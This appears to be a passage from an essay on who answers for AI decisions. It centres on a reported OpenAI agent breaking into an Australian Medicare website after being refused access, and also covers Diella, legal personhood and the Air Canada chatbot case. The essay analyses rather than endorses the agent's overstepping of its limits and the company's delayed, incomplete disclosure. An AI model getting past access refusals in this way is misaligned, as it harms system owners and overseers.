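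But reviewers do catch mistakes. Even with seconds to decide, Kahn and colleagues' participants resisted most of the wrong advice they received, and a benefits official with a file in front of her has far more information. If Harker reviews only recommended refusals, wrongly overruling the system costs the office some money, whereas catching an error may save a man's home. She would also have more time for each case. If 30 of the 90 recommendations are refusals, she has 15 minutes for each, which is enough to read the file.

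A second reason is answerability, because Petrie needs someone who can hear his objection, reconsider the decision and admit that the office was wrong. A system could write a justification, and the people in the bail experiment would expect one, but it is of little use to him if nobody with authority will act on his reply.

Reviewing each decision becomes impractical when a system takes many small steps by itself. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine a research leader whose AI agent handles dozens of messages an hour. If she had to approve every reply, the agent would save her little work. They propose that she set rules in advance, including when the agent must stop and ask her, and later inspect what it did and revise the rules. They hold her strictly answerable, in Kiener's sense, for what the agent does, because she had the opportunity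 to take precautions. She would still need time to read the logs and the competence to understand them. If her employer chose the agent and fixed its rules, she would also need the authority to change the rules or switch the agent off.

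## The OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal: the view of AI as an agent

On 19 June 2026 (18 June in the United States), an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into a website of Services Australia, the successor to the department behind Robodebt. An AI agent in this sense is a language model that has a goal and tools, such as a web browser, and works out its own steps towards the goal. OpenAI had asked this one how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The agent broke in after the website blocked its access to some information.

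Judge Horne chose Loomis's sentence, and commanders approved the target at Minab, but nobody at OpenAI chose to break into the Medicare portal. The company says it did not know of the break-in until August. The incident is therefore a better test than the other two cases of the agency account, which holds that some AI systems act in their own right.

### The break-in and the delay

Researchers use the website to look up totals for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The site is separate from the systems that hold individual claims. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It retrieved some non-public material from the Medicare site,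 but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. The team was reviewing billions of earlier training and evaluation runs, after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and others in July. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days later, in an email to an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the email the next afternoon, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

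People at OpenAI knew about the break-in and did not report it, so assigning responsibility for those 29 days does not require a theory of machine agency. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first and should have spoken much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. That email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. OpenAI's public account later in September listed credentials among the things the model had accessed, according to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026).

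### How people described who acted

OpenAI told Information Age that "our models took actions we did not intend". The company's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), also attributes the unauthorised access to government websites to the models. But Kwon told the inquiry that agents "can be used in an accidental way", as though the agent were a tool that someone at OpenAI had used carelessly.

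Ministers were inconsistent too. Albanese said that the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". But when a journalist asked whether a foreign state was behind the break-in, he replied that it was OpenAI doing research with AI, according to The Indian Express' *An OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website*. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". His comparison with a gun treats AI as a tool. It also implies that ignorance can be culpable, since anyone who picks up a gun has a duty to find out whether it is loaded.

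In its press release, the government referred to a "rogue AI agent". "Rogue" suggests that the agent had stopped working for OpenAI, but it was still trying to answer OpenAI's question. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, Dana McKay of RMIT University similarly objects to the word "misaligned", calling it "a bit disingenuous" because these models are programmed to overcome obstacles. In Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?*, the security executive Loris Degioanni argues that much of what people call autonomy is an agent filling in blanks that humans left. OpenAI's question didn't specify what to do if the figures were unavailable, but a human researcher would have known, without being told, that she was not allowed to break in.

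### Why OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty

Unauthorised access to restricted data is a crime in Australia, but the offence requires intention or knowledge. The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that an AI agent cannot have either in law. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had either, which is very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a court can find a company at fault because its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated an offence. But the Code deals with the conduct of a company's employees, agents and officers, and an "agent" in law is normally a person who acts on someone else's behalf.

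Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It adds that OpenAI is not expected to face consequences and that the agent broke no current law. Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* describes the legal position as unclear. When journalists asked Albanese whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. The lack of a prosecution is therefore weak evidence that the company acted lawfully, and it is not evidence either way about whether the company was to blame.

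On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident, though it did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation was to consider making AI companies report such incidents within a fixed time. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged to parliament that companies could decide for themselves whether to disclose them. The government also plans a regulator for AI safety, with legislation to follow in 2027.

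Another recommendation was to consider a new "failure to prevent" offence. As Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes it, a company would commit the offence if it was responsible for developing an AI model that "engages in harmful conduct" and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company is guilty if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official for its benefit, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A bribery case involves a human who has committed a crime, but with an AI agent there may be no other offender, so the company's liability would depend on what counts as harmful conduct and reasonable steps.

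In *Humans or robots?*, Taylor (2026) quotes the lawyer Avinash Singh, who says that no current offence covers harm that AI causes without human intent or negligence. The proposed offence would fill less of that gap than it seems to, because a company that fails to take reasonable steps is arguably negligent already, and a careful company whose agent still did harm would be innocent under the new law too. However, prosecutors would no longer have to prove that anyone at the company intended the break-in or knew about it, or first decide whether the agent was a tool or had acted in its own right.

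The wording covers the company that develops a model, but not a deployer that builds a careless agent from another company's model. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in June, so this case does not show that weakness. Michael Duffy, a legal scholar at Monash University, expects that it will be difficult to prove fault and to work out which harms were foreseeable, according to Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm*.

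The threat of prosecution may also make companies less willing to report what they find. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the review therefore recommended looking at protections for those who disclose incidents. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) describes a parliamentary committee's version of the idea, in which regulators could not use a compulsory report to penalise the company but could still investigate independently. This gives up some punishment in return for answerability, which seems worthwhile when the company may be the only party that knows about the incident.

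### Floridi and Sanders: moral agents without minds

The law treats the agent as something that cannot commit an offence. Some philosophers nevertheless think that such a system can do wrong. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders set the least demanding criteria in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). On their definition, an agent is interactive, autonomous and adaptable:

- It is interactive if it and its surroundings can act on each other.
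- It is autonomous if it can change its own state without a direct response to something outside.
- It is adaptable if its interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

An ordinary thermostat is interactive but always follows the same rule. Floridi and Sanders call an agent a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil, even if it has no mind, feelings or free will.

Whether a system meets the criteria depends on which features an observer takes into account, which they call the level of abstraction. Someone watching a program learn noughts and crosses sees it change how it plays, while someone reading the code may see one fixed rule that updates some stored numbers.

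OpenAI's agent was clearly interactive, and it was autonomous because it took further steps after the refusal without a new instruction. Adaptability is harder to judge. The numbers a language model has learned normally stay fixed while it works on a task, so in one sense the agent's rules did not change. But an observer who saw only its behaviour would say that the refusal changed how it approached the website. At that level, it meets all three criteria. Because the break-in was a wrong, though a small one, OpenAI's agent was a moral agent by this definition.

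Floridi and Sanders distinguish being accountable from being responsible, which makes that conclusion less dramatic than it sounds. They call an agent accountable for a wrong if it is the source of the wrong, and responsible only if it also has the mental states that make blame appropriate. "Accountable" here does not mean answerable. They compare artificial agents with rescue dogs. A dog that finds a lost walker is the source of something good, and we reward it, but we do not suppose that it was doing its duty. When an artificial agent does harm, the people who run it can modify it, disconnect it from other systems or delete it. OpenAI responded in a similar way by adding network restrictions and monitoring.

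The distinction lets people say that a wrong occurred, and that the agent needs correcting, before they have found anyone who intended it. The risk is that they leave the people involved out of the description. Deborah Johnson, who defends the tool account, and Keith Miller objected that a system looks autonomous only at a level of abstraction that leaves out its designers. That is a fair warning about how others might use the theory, though Floridi and Sanders do not claim that a machine's accountability excuses anyone else. If OpenAI announced that its agent was accountable for the break-in, it would be using the word as Floridi and Sanders define it, but it would mislead almost everyone who heard it.

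In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), Floridi argues that AI has separated the ability to act successfully from the need to be intelligent. On this view, the agent only had to register that one route had failed and try another, which it could do without understanding that somebody was forbidding it to do something. It may have treated a "no" merely as an obstacle, whereas a person who "doesn't accept no for an answer" recognises that it is a prohibition.

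OpenAI could test this by giving the same model the same task many times, with the website reporting a technical fault in some runs and stating that access was forbidden in others. If the model gave up far more often when told that access was forbidden, it would be distinguishing prohibitions from faults. This would still not show that it understood why access was forbidden.

### List: agents that can be held responsible

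Christian List, Pettit's collaborator on group agents, sets a higher standard in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues that we already hold companies responsible, and if that practice makes sense, responsibility cannot require being human. For List, an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can make moral judgements about its options and act on them, has access to the information it needs to make those judgements, and has the control needed to choose. The table shows how these conditions apply to OpenAI and to its agent.

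| Condition | OpenAI as a company | The agent |
|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | Managers can weigh the value of a test against the risk to outsiders, and can cancel it | It could probably write a good paragraph on why hacking is wrong, but nothing published shows that such judgements guided its actions |
| Information | Staff could examine the records of its runs, and eventually did | It received the refusal but may not have recognised a prohibition |
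| Control | The company chose the task, the safeguards and the access to the internet | It had the option of reporting that the figures were unavailable |

The agent does best on control and worst on moral judgement. One failure does not prove that it lacked moral judgement altogether, since a thief can know that stealing is wrong and still be to blame for doing it. We would need to know how the agent behaved in many situations to see whether it showed the pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require. An agent that usually stopped at prohibitions, gave the right reason and changed its plans when the reason changed would be a serious candidate for responsibility on List's view.

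List also thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems work as moral agents or somebody has arranged to take on the liability. The stakes depend on what an agent can reach as well as on its task. Even an agent searching for statistics can reach hospitals and banks as easily as a table of medicine costs if it is on the open internet.

### Did the agent choose?

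List's condition of control raises the question of whether a machine that runs on fixed calculations can choose anything. *Can AI Systems Have Free Will?* argues that a system has free will, in the sense List thinks useful, if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that has goals, chooses between alternatives and controls what it does as a result. He advises against looking for anything mysterious or random in the machinery. Frank Martela reached a similar conclusion in 2025 about agents built on language models, and called what they have "functional free will". The Medicare agent probably qualifies by this test, because it is hard to explain the break-in without saying that the agent was trying to get some figures, was refused and took one of several possible next steps.

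One objection to saying that the model chose to break in is that language models produce text partly by chance. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and a separate procedure, called sampling, draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose, to simplify, that after the refusal the model gives a 70 per cent probability to reporting that the figures are unavailable and 30 per cent to looking for another way in. In one run the draw falls on the second option, and in another, with exactly the same model and refusal, it falls on the first. The difference between the two runs has nothing to do with the merits of breaking in, so it seems wrong to say that the model chose to do it.

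The objection is right that a random draw does not make a system free. A person who decided by rolling dice would have chosen only to roll them. But an operator can switch the draw off, so that the model always continues with the most probable word, and this hardly settles whether the model chooses. How the model arrives at the 70 and the 30 matters more. If a warning on the website that entry was a crime would have changed them to 99 and 1, the process responds to reasons to some extent, even if a random draw follows. If no warning would have changed them, the process is much less like choosing.

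Sampling also puts the company in a different position from the agent, much as a ministry that plans thousands of patrols differs from an officer who orders one. A fault that occurs once in 100 million runs will occur about ten times in a billion, and a company that carries out billions of runs can measure the rate and decide whether it is acceptable. Someone at OpenAI chose to keep running the agent, even if the agent itself made no choice.

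### Véliz: does a moral agent have to feel?

Carissa Véliz argues in *Moral Zombies* (2021) that no algorithm without feelings can be a moral agent, however sensibly it behaves. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. Véliz argues that a zombie could not be morally responsible, because acting for moral reasons requires understanding what is bad about harming someone, which requires knowing what pain is like. A being that feels nothing could hold values only as items on a list, perhaps with numerical weights. It would not care about any of them, so it could not act out of concern for them. Véliz thinks the same is true of algorithms.

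If the Medicare agent felt nothing, as most people assume, it fails this test. However, the argument is most persuasive about cruelty, whereas the agent ignored a restriction on access. A person can understand that a locked door is meant to keep people out, without having to think about pain. Véliz could answer that such rules matter because somebody minds what happens when people break them, so an entity to which nothing mattered might know the rule but not understand why it matters.

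Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by what it does. On their view, valuing other people's privacy means noticing threats to it, giving up other goals for its sake, and objecting when someone violates it. A machine that reliably did all this would value privacy, whether or not it felt anything. They can add that people born unable to feel physical pain still learn that it is wrong to hurt others, though this example offers limited support because such people know fear, grief and other kinds of suffering.

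Véliz would say that a machine that behaves in all these ways but feels nothing is another zombie. More evidence about behaviour could not settle her disagreement with functionalists, since both sides can accept all of it. But they need not disagree about this case. The agent did not give up its goal for anyone's sake, so nothing it did in June would lead a functionalist to conclude that it valued what the restriction protected.

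The disagreement matters more for List's comparison with companies. We hold OpenAI responsible even though, like the benefits office, it feels nothing, which seems to be a counterexample to Véliz's view. She could reply that a company makes its moral judgements through people who do feel. The three-member board described earlier weakens this reply, because a board can reach a conclusion that most of its members reject. But each vote still comes from someone who can care about the people affected. Companies therefore show that a responsible agent need not be human, but not that an agent can be responsible when nobody involved feels anything.

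### Employers and employees

Even if an AI agent can act in its own right, whoever sent it is not necessarily less responsible. People have long worked through other agents, and the rules for employers do not assume that more responsibility for one party means less for the other. The participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiment, however, did judge users to be less responsible in such cases.

Suppose a research firm sends an employee to a records office for some figures. If the clerk refuses and the employee climbs the fence that night and copies the files, the employee is to blame. In Australia and other countries with English-style law, the firm will often have to pay for the damage too, even if it did nothing wrong. This is called vicarious liability, and it covers harm that employees do in the course of their employment. Under a traditional test from the legal scholar John Salmond, an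 unauthorised way of doing authorised work counts as part of the job, though courts have since refined the test. The firm has a better defence if the employee broke in for his own purposes.

These rules were made for human employees and do not automatically extend to software. The comparison is still useful because OpenAI's agent did authorised research in an unauthorised way, and no one has found that it had purposes of its own. Vicarious liability holds employers responsible for what someone else did, so the fact that an agent acted is not enough to release the employer. Joanna Smykowski, a New York lawyer, told Live Science that she doubts a company can avoid responsibility by saying the AI acted on its own.

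A firm may be blameless for an employee's break-in if it chose him carefully, trained him and told him to obey the law, because it was entitled to rely on his judgement. OpenAI could use this defence only if it had good evidence that its agent would respect a refusal. It also had means of control that no employer has. It had trained the agent's habits, it could have tested them against thousands of simulated refusals, and it decided to run the agent without the usual safeguards. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that preventing such attacks can be as simple as disconnecting the computer from the internet. Disconnecting it would have made the research task harder, but OpenAI could instead have limited the agent to a list of approved sites or to public files.

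How much blame OpenAI deserves also depends on what it should have foreseen in June. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later. Britain's AI Security Institute has since reported that agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs, but those were cybersecurity tests, and the report came too late to serve as a warning. But Albanese pointed out that OpenAI had itself warned of the risks of its technology. If blame requires only that the company could foresee some unauthorised action by an agent with internet access and few safeguards, OpenAI seems to be to blame. If it requires a specific warning that a search for statistics might end in a break-in, no published evidence shows that OpenAI had one. It would be much harder for the company to plead ignorance if a similar incident happened after the July attack.

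Employers also have duties that do not depend on how an employee behaves. According to Dynamic Business, Ed Santow, of the University of Technology Sydney, compares the proposed rules for AI with workplace safety law, under which unreasonable conduct leads to a civil penalty and reckless disregard for safety can lead to criminal charges. He expects the civil penalties to be more useful. Walsh doubts that fines can deter companies this rich and wants the people in charge to face criminal liability. Under both approaches, the company would be judged by the precautions it took, however capable its agent was.

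Services Australia is also partly responsible, because its website was an outdated system and its staff took a day and a half to notice the email. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites. The advice is sensible, but OpenAI cannot blame weak security for what its agent did, just as an employer cannot blame a low fence for an employee's trespassing.

If OpenAI had strong evidence that a future model understood and respected prohibitions, and the model broke into a website anyway, the company might be no more to blame than the careful research firm. It would still have to explain what happened and repair the damage, and waiting 29 days to tell the victim would still be wrong.

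## AI systems as ministers and legal persons: proposals and refusals

OpenAI's agent held no office and had no legal standing, so nobody could appoint, sue or fine it. Governments could give AI systems an office or legal status. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as his minister for public procurement. In 2017 the European Parliament had suggested that some robots might become "electronic persons". A system with an office or legal status might take on liability, even if it cannot deserve blame, and the people who built or deployed it might then be liable for less.

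### Albania's virtual minister

Diella, whose name means "sun", began as a chatbot on the Albanian government's website for public services. According to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026), the state agency AKSHI built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Rama promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". On 18 September 2025 the government showed parliament a video of an avatar in folk costume, and the script included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional".

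The president's decrees were more cautious. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella was missing from the official list of ministers, and that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The decree appointing Rama gave him "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". This operational responsibility makes Rama the person to ask about the system, but it doesn't settle who would be liable for a rigged contract. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate* (2026) reports that opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Rama said he was delegating only fast data processing, not final decisions.

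Diella does not seem to have decided anything in at least its first weeks in office. DW found no evidence in October 2025 that it had a real part in decisions, and an Albanian IT specialist called it "just a chatbot". In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement, in which Diella is to oversee procedures and a second system, Gjoni, is to handle some processes. He still spoke of the two systems' control over tenders in the future tense. He also said losing bidders would be able to check every page by hand, according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. If he keeps this promise, the checks will do more for answerability than making Diella a minister did.

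Diella has no relatives to favour or friends to give contracts to, as its script in parliament noted, but the people who choose its data and instructions do. Prosecutors suspect the head of AKSHI and her deputy of rigging tenders for a criminal group, and placed both under house arrest. 24 Orë's *OCCRP*, which summarises an investigation by a network of journalists, adds that no court had convicted them and that Diella's own development was not among the suspect contracts. The case still shows that an incorruptible minister cannot guarantee fair tenders, because someone who controlled the data could steer a contract to a cousin's firm and the award would look like the result of a calculation. The Lowy Institute's *Albania's AI-generated minister* quotes an observer's joke about unpopular decisions, "blame the bot", which is a fair summary of agency laundering.

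Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. The court refused on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. It held that the decrees laid down no general rule it could review, and that the members had no standing to bring a dispute about powers. It still described Diella as an instrument with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently. The court said that responsibility for anything done through AI always remains with the body or official that the law gives the power to, and that technology is no excuse for avoiding it, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026).

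Here a constitutional court states the tool account, though in a case it declined to decide on the merits. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that they thought that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility, and that presenting Diella as one was more than a question of image. They have a point, because a title affects whom people think they should complain to. On the majority's reasoning, a bidder who loses a contract because Diella misread a document should complain to the authority that awarded it, while Rama answers for the system. An official who has to sign the award without seeing how Diella ranked the bids would be in much the same position as Harker.

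### What makes something a legal person

The court also gave reasons why Diella is not a ministry, none of which concerned whether it has a mind. According to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), Diella has no organisational structure, no assets of its own and no independent legal responsibility.

A legal person is anything that the law treats as a holder of rights and duties, usually including the ability to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies and newborn babies are legal persons. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and provided for two people to act on its behalf, though nobody thinks that the river can tell right from wrong. A legislature could likewise make an AI system a legal person whether or not it met the criteria for moral agency that Floridi, List and Véliz dispute.

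A legal person can also have some rights and duties without having others. A company can own land but cannot vote or marry. An AI system might have only a bank account and the capacity to be sued, without any right against being switched off. Objections to "robot rights" do not apply to a proposal this narrow, which has to be judged by whether it would be useful.

### The fund and the shield

In February 2017, the European Parliament adopted a resolution on civil law rules for robotics. Among other options, it asked the European Commission to consider eventually giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons". This status would have the narrow purpose of making the robots responsible for compensating for any damage they caused.

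The case for electronic personhood starts from harms that are nobody's fault. If a learning robot injures a pedestrian even though everyone involved took proper care, she can't get compensation under a law that requires fault. If the robot were an electronic person, it could hold its own money, paid in by its maker and owner or taken from its earnings. The pedestrian could then claim against that fund without finding out which of a dozen firms had contributed to the accident.

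Suppose a city has 1,000 delivery robots. Each has a 1 per cent chance per year of injuring someone through no one's fault, and each injury costs €200,000. The city can expect ten such injuries a year, costing €2 million in total, or €2,000 per robot.

| Arrangement | The owner pays | The injured person receives |
|---|---|---|
| The law requires fault | Nothing | Nothing |
| The robot is a legal person with €50,000, and the owner is not liable | €50,000, once | €50,000 |
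| The owner is liable without fault and must insure | About €2,000 a year, plus the insurer's costs | €200,000 |

Electronic personhood is better for the victim than a law that requires fault, but worse than ordinary compulsory insurance. Its supporters can reply that the robot should be insured too, but the insurance would pay the victim the same amount if the policy were in the owner's name. The 2017 resolution listed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund as options separate from personhood. Having a single defendant is a real advantage, but a law can provide one by naming who is liable, as German law does with the keeper of a car. Personhood would matter most for an agent that kept running after its owner had disappeared, but even then a public fund could pay, as many countries' funds do for people hit by uninsured drivers.

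Joanna Bryson, who opposes treating machines as responsible, and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argue against electronic persons in *Of, for, and by the People* (2017). They accept that the law could create such persons, but they expect two kinds of abuse. People could use an electronic person to shield themselves from liability, and an electronic person could itself violate someone's rights, leaving the victim with no effective way to hold it to account.

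An example shows how making robots legal persons would shield firms from liability. Suppose a firm can earn an extra €80,000 by letting a robot drive dangerously fast, and the robot then causes €200,000 of damage. If the firm is liable, it loses €120,000. If only the robot is liable and its fund holds €50,000, the firm loses only the fund and comes out €30,000 ahead, while the victim bears the remaining €150,000 of damage.

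Firms already use subsidiaries to limit their liability, and defenders of electronic personhood can point out that nobody proposes to abolish companies because of it. But limited liability lets people invest in a business without risking their homes, and a company has directors who owe duties and can go to prison. It is hard to see what an electronic person would add to justify a second layer of protection.

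A legal person can also leave its creditors with nobody to pursue. The International Tin Council, an organisation of governments that tried to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. The House of Lords held in 1989 that the member states, which included some of the world's richest, were not liable for its debts, because the council was a separate legal person. The creditors had to settle for part of what they were owed.

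In 2018 more than 150 experts in law, robotics and ethics wrote to the Commission to oppose electronic personhood. They argued that a robot's legal status could not be modelled on a human's, because the robot would then hold human rights, or on a company's, because a company has people who direct it. The first argument is weak, since the law can grant some rights without others. The second is better, because even the Whanganui River, a legal person in New Zealand, has people who speak for it. If an electronic person needed such people too, a victim would reasonably ask why they should not be liable.

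The Commission never proposed the new status. An expert group advising it on liability concluded in 2019 that AI systems did not need legal personality. In 2020 Parliament itself declared that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience.

### Laws against personhood, and a chatbot's bad advice

Some American states have pre-emptively ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 denying personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from granting or recognising AI personhood. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient, preventing them from owning property, marrying or running companies, and making people and firms responsible for harm the systems cause.

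A bare ban prevents the shield, but the pedestrian still has to prove fault unless some other law helps her. A ban on AI personhood also might not apply to a company controlled by software. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American company law might already allow such a company to have no human members, in which case the legal person would be the company. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this arrangement. Ohio's bill would address it by keeping AI systems out of company management.

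The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has made no recommendation on the question. Its discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) treats legal personality as a potentially radical option for situations in which no existing person is liable, but also recognises the danger that it could shield people from liability. A legislature that took up the idea would have to define the new legal person. One language model can run in thousands of copies at once, under different instructions and for different customers. If the model is the person, one customer's accident could empty the fund for all the others. If each running copy is a person, most of them would cease to exist within minutes, long before anyone could sue.

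A Canadian tribunal considered a crude version of the idea in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but the airline did not allow applications after travel, as another page of its website explained. When the airline refused him the money, he took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

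Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, said this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that Air Canada had to take reasonable care to make the website accurate. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

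The airline also said that Moffatt could have found the right information by following a link the chatbot had given him. Rivers replied that customers have no reason to treat one page of a website as more trustworthy than another. This second finding, about what Moffatt was entitled to believe, put the duty to check on the airline, while rejecting the chatbot as a defendant had only removed an excuse. A small claims decision binds no other court, but few judges seem likely to disagree.

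### What punishing an AI system could achieve

A legal person can be prosecuted, as companies are. Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argue in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that convicting an AI system would be coherent and might do some good, but that more modest changes to the law governing people would probably work better. Their conclusion seems right when we consider each of the usual purposes of punishment separately.

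The threat of punishment deters only those who anticipate the penalty and want to avoid it. A language model might well behave differently if its instructions mentioned a fine, but its developer can change its behaviour directly through training and test whether the change worked. Punishing the system might also deter its owner, who would lose a valuable asset. The penalty would then be in effect a fine on the owner, and a court could set the amount more accurately by fining the owner instead.

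Engineers can reform a model by retraining it, without a criminal conviction. Treating the repair as a punishment could limit it to what the offence deserves, even when the danger calls for more. For example, a harmless slip may reveal a fault that justifies withdrawing the model altogether.

Victims usually seek compensation through civil law, while a criminal fine normally goes to the state. If an electronic person had €50,000 and a court fined it before its victim claimed compensation, less money would be left for the victim.

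The remaining purpose of punishment is to express blame. When a court convicts someone, it publicly tells the victim that she was wronged and not just unlucky. Christina Mulligan argued in *Revenge Against Robots* (2018) that punishing a robot might give victims real satisfaction. Courts have punished nonhumans before. In 1386 a court in Falaise, Normandy, had a sow executed for killing a child. If Danaher is right that people will look for scapegoats, it is less terrible to condemn a robot than an innocent engineer.

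However, a public inquiry can also acknowledge that a victim was wronged and investigate why. Deleting a model might satisfy the public before anyone had investigated the company, and other copies of the model might still be running. People normally condemn someone who can understand the condemnation and might be sorry. An AI system capable of that might have moral claims of its own, like Sparrow's suffering machine.

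### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued over whether people should hand over decisions once AI makes them better, a much larger version of Rama's idea. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. On this view, once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to hand over authority is irrational and perhaps unethical. Its supporters draw a comparison with self-driving cars, which they think people should let take over once statistics show that the cars are safer.

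Mills connected this view with remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". He also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

Other executives had been speaking against a handover that month without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay" with one. OpenAI's Sam Altman said offering a cure for cancer in exchange for all "agency and control and voice in the future" was a terrible sales pitch, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. He and his colleague Greg Brockman also rejected a gradual handover. Altman thinks preventing one means taking into account competition between companies and accidental as well as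 deliberate transfers of control, as Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports.

In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Amodei replied on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering human free will. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always claimed it makes better or faster decisions, but that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He thinks the same argument rules out government by AI. He treated letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, as a separate question, on which his view is mixed. He said automation will save lives, but society may want limits where it threatens jobs or where AI builds its own successors. He also said that rival companies automate just as much, and accused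 some of their leaders of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. He defended an earlier remark about autonomous weapons but did not mention the one about life-critical cases.

All three chief figures therefore reject government by AI, at least in public. But Amodei's distinction between governing and performing a task leaves much unsettled, because many official decisions are both. Ranking bids for a road contract is a task that software may do well, and awarding the contract is an exercise of public power. Sentencing Loomis and refusing Petrie's claim also combine the two. Statistics might show that a system makes fewer mistakes with tenders than officials do, just as accident statistics can show that a car drives more safely than people do, but they cannot show that the system has a right to decide.

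The executives argued mainly about who should make decisions and said much less about who would answer for them. A hospital that lets an AI system set drug doses is answerable for that choice as long as it can reverse it. If the hospital could no longer run without the system, its later managers would answer for something they could not change. One of the Albanian court's conditions for using AI in government partly guards against this. According to Radio Nacional, officials must be able to suspend a system if there is a risk that someone has manipulated its data.

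## European Union law: dividing duties between the makers and users of AI

The European Union decided against making AI systems legal persons, so its law divides duties and costs among people and organisations. The AI Act of 2024 assigns operational responsibility by setting out what the makers and users of AI systems must do before anything goes wrong. The revised Product Liability Directive, also from 2024, assigns liability by making manufacturers pay for certain kinds of harm that defective products cause. Neither law depends on whether an AI system is an agent. The AI Act defines AI systems partly by their "varying levels of autonomy", but gives them no duties.

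### What developers and deployers must do

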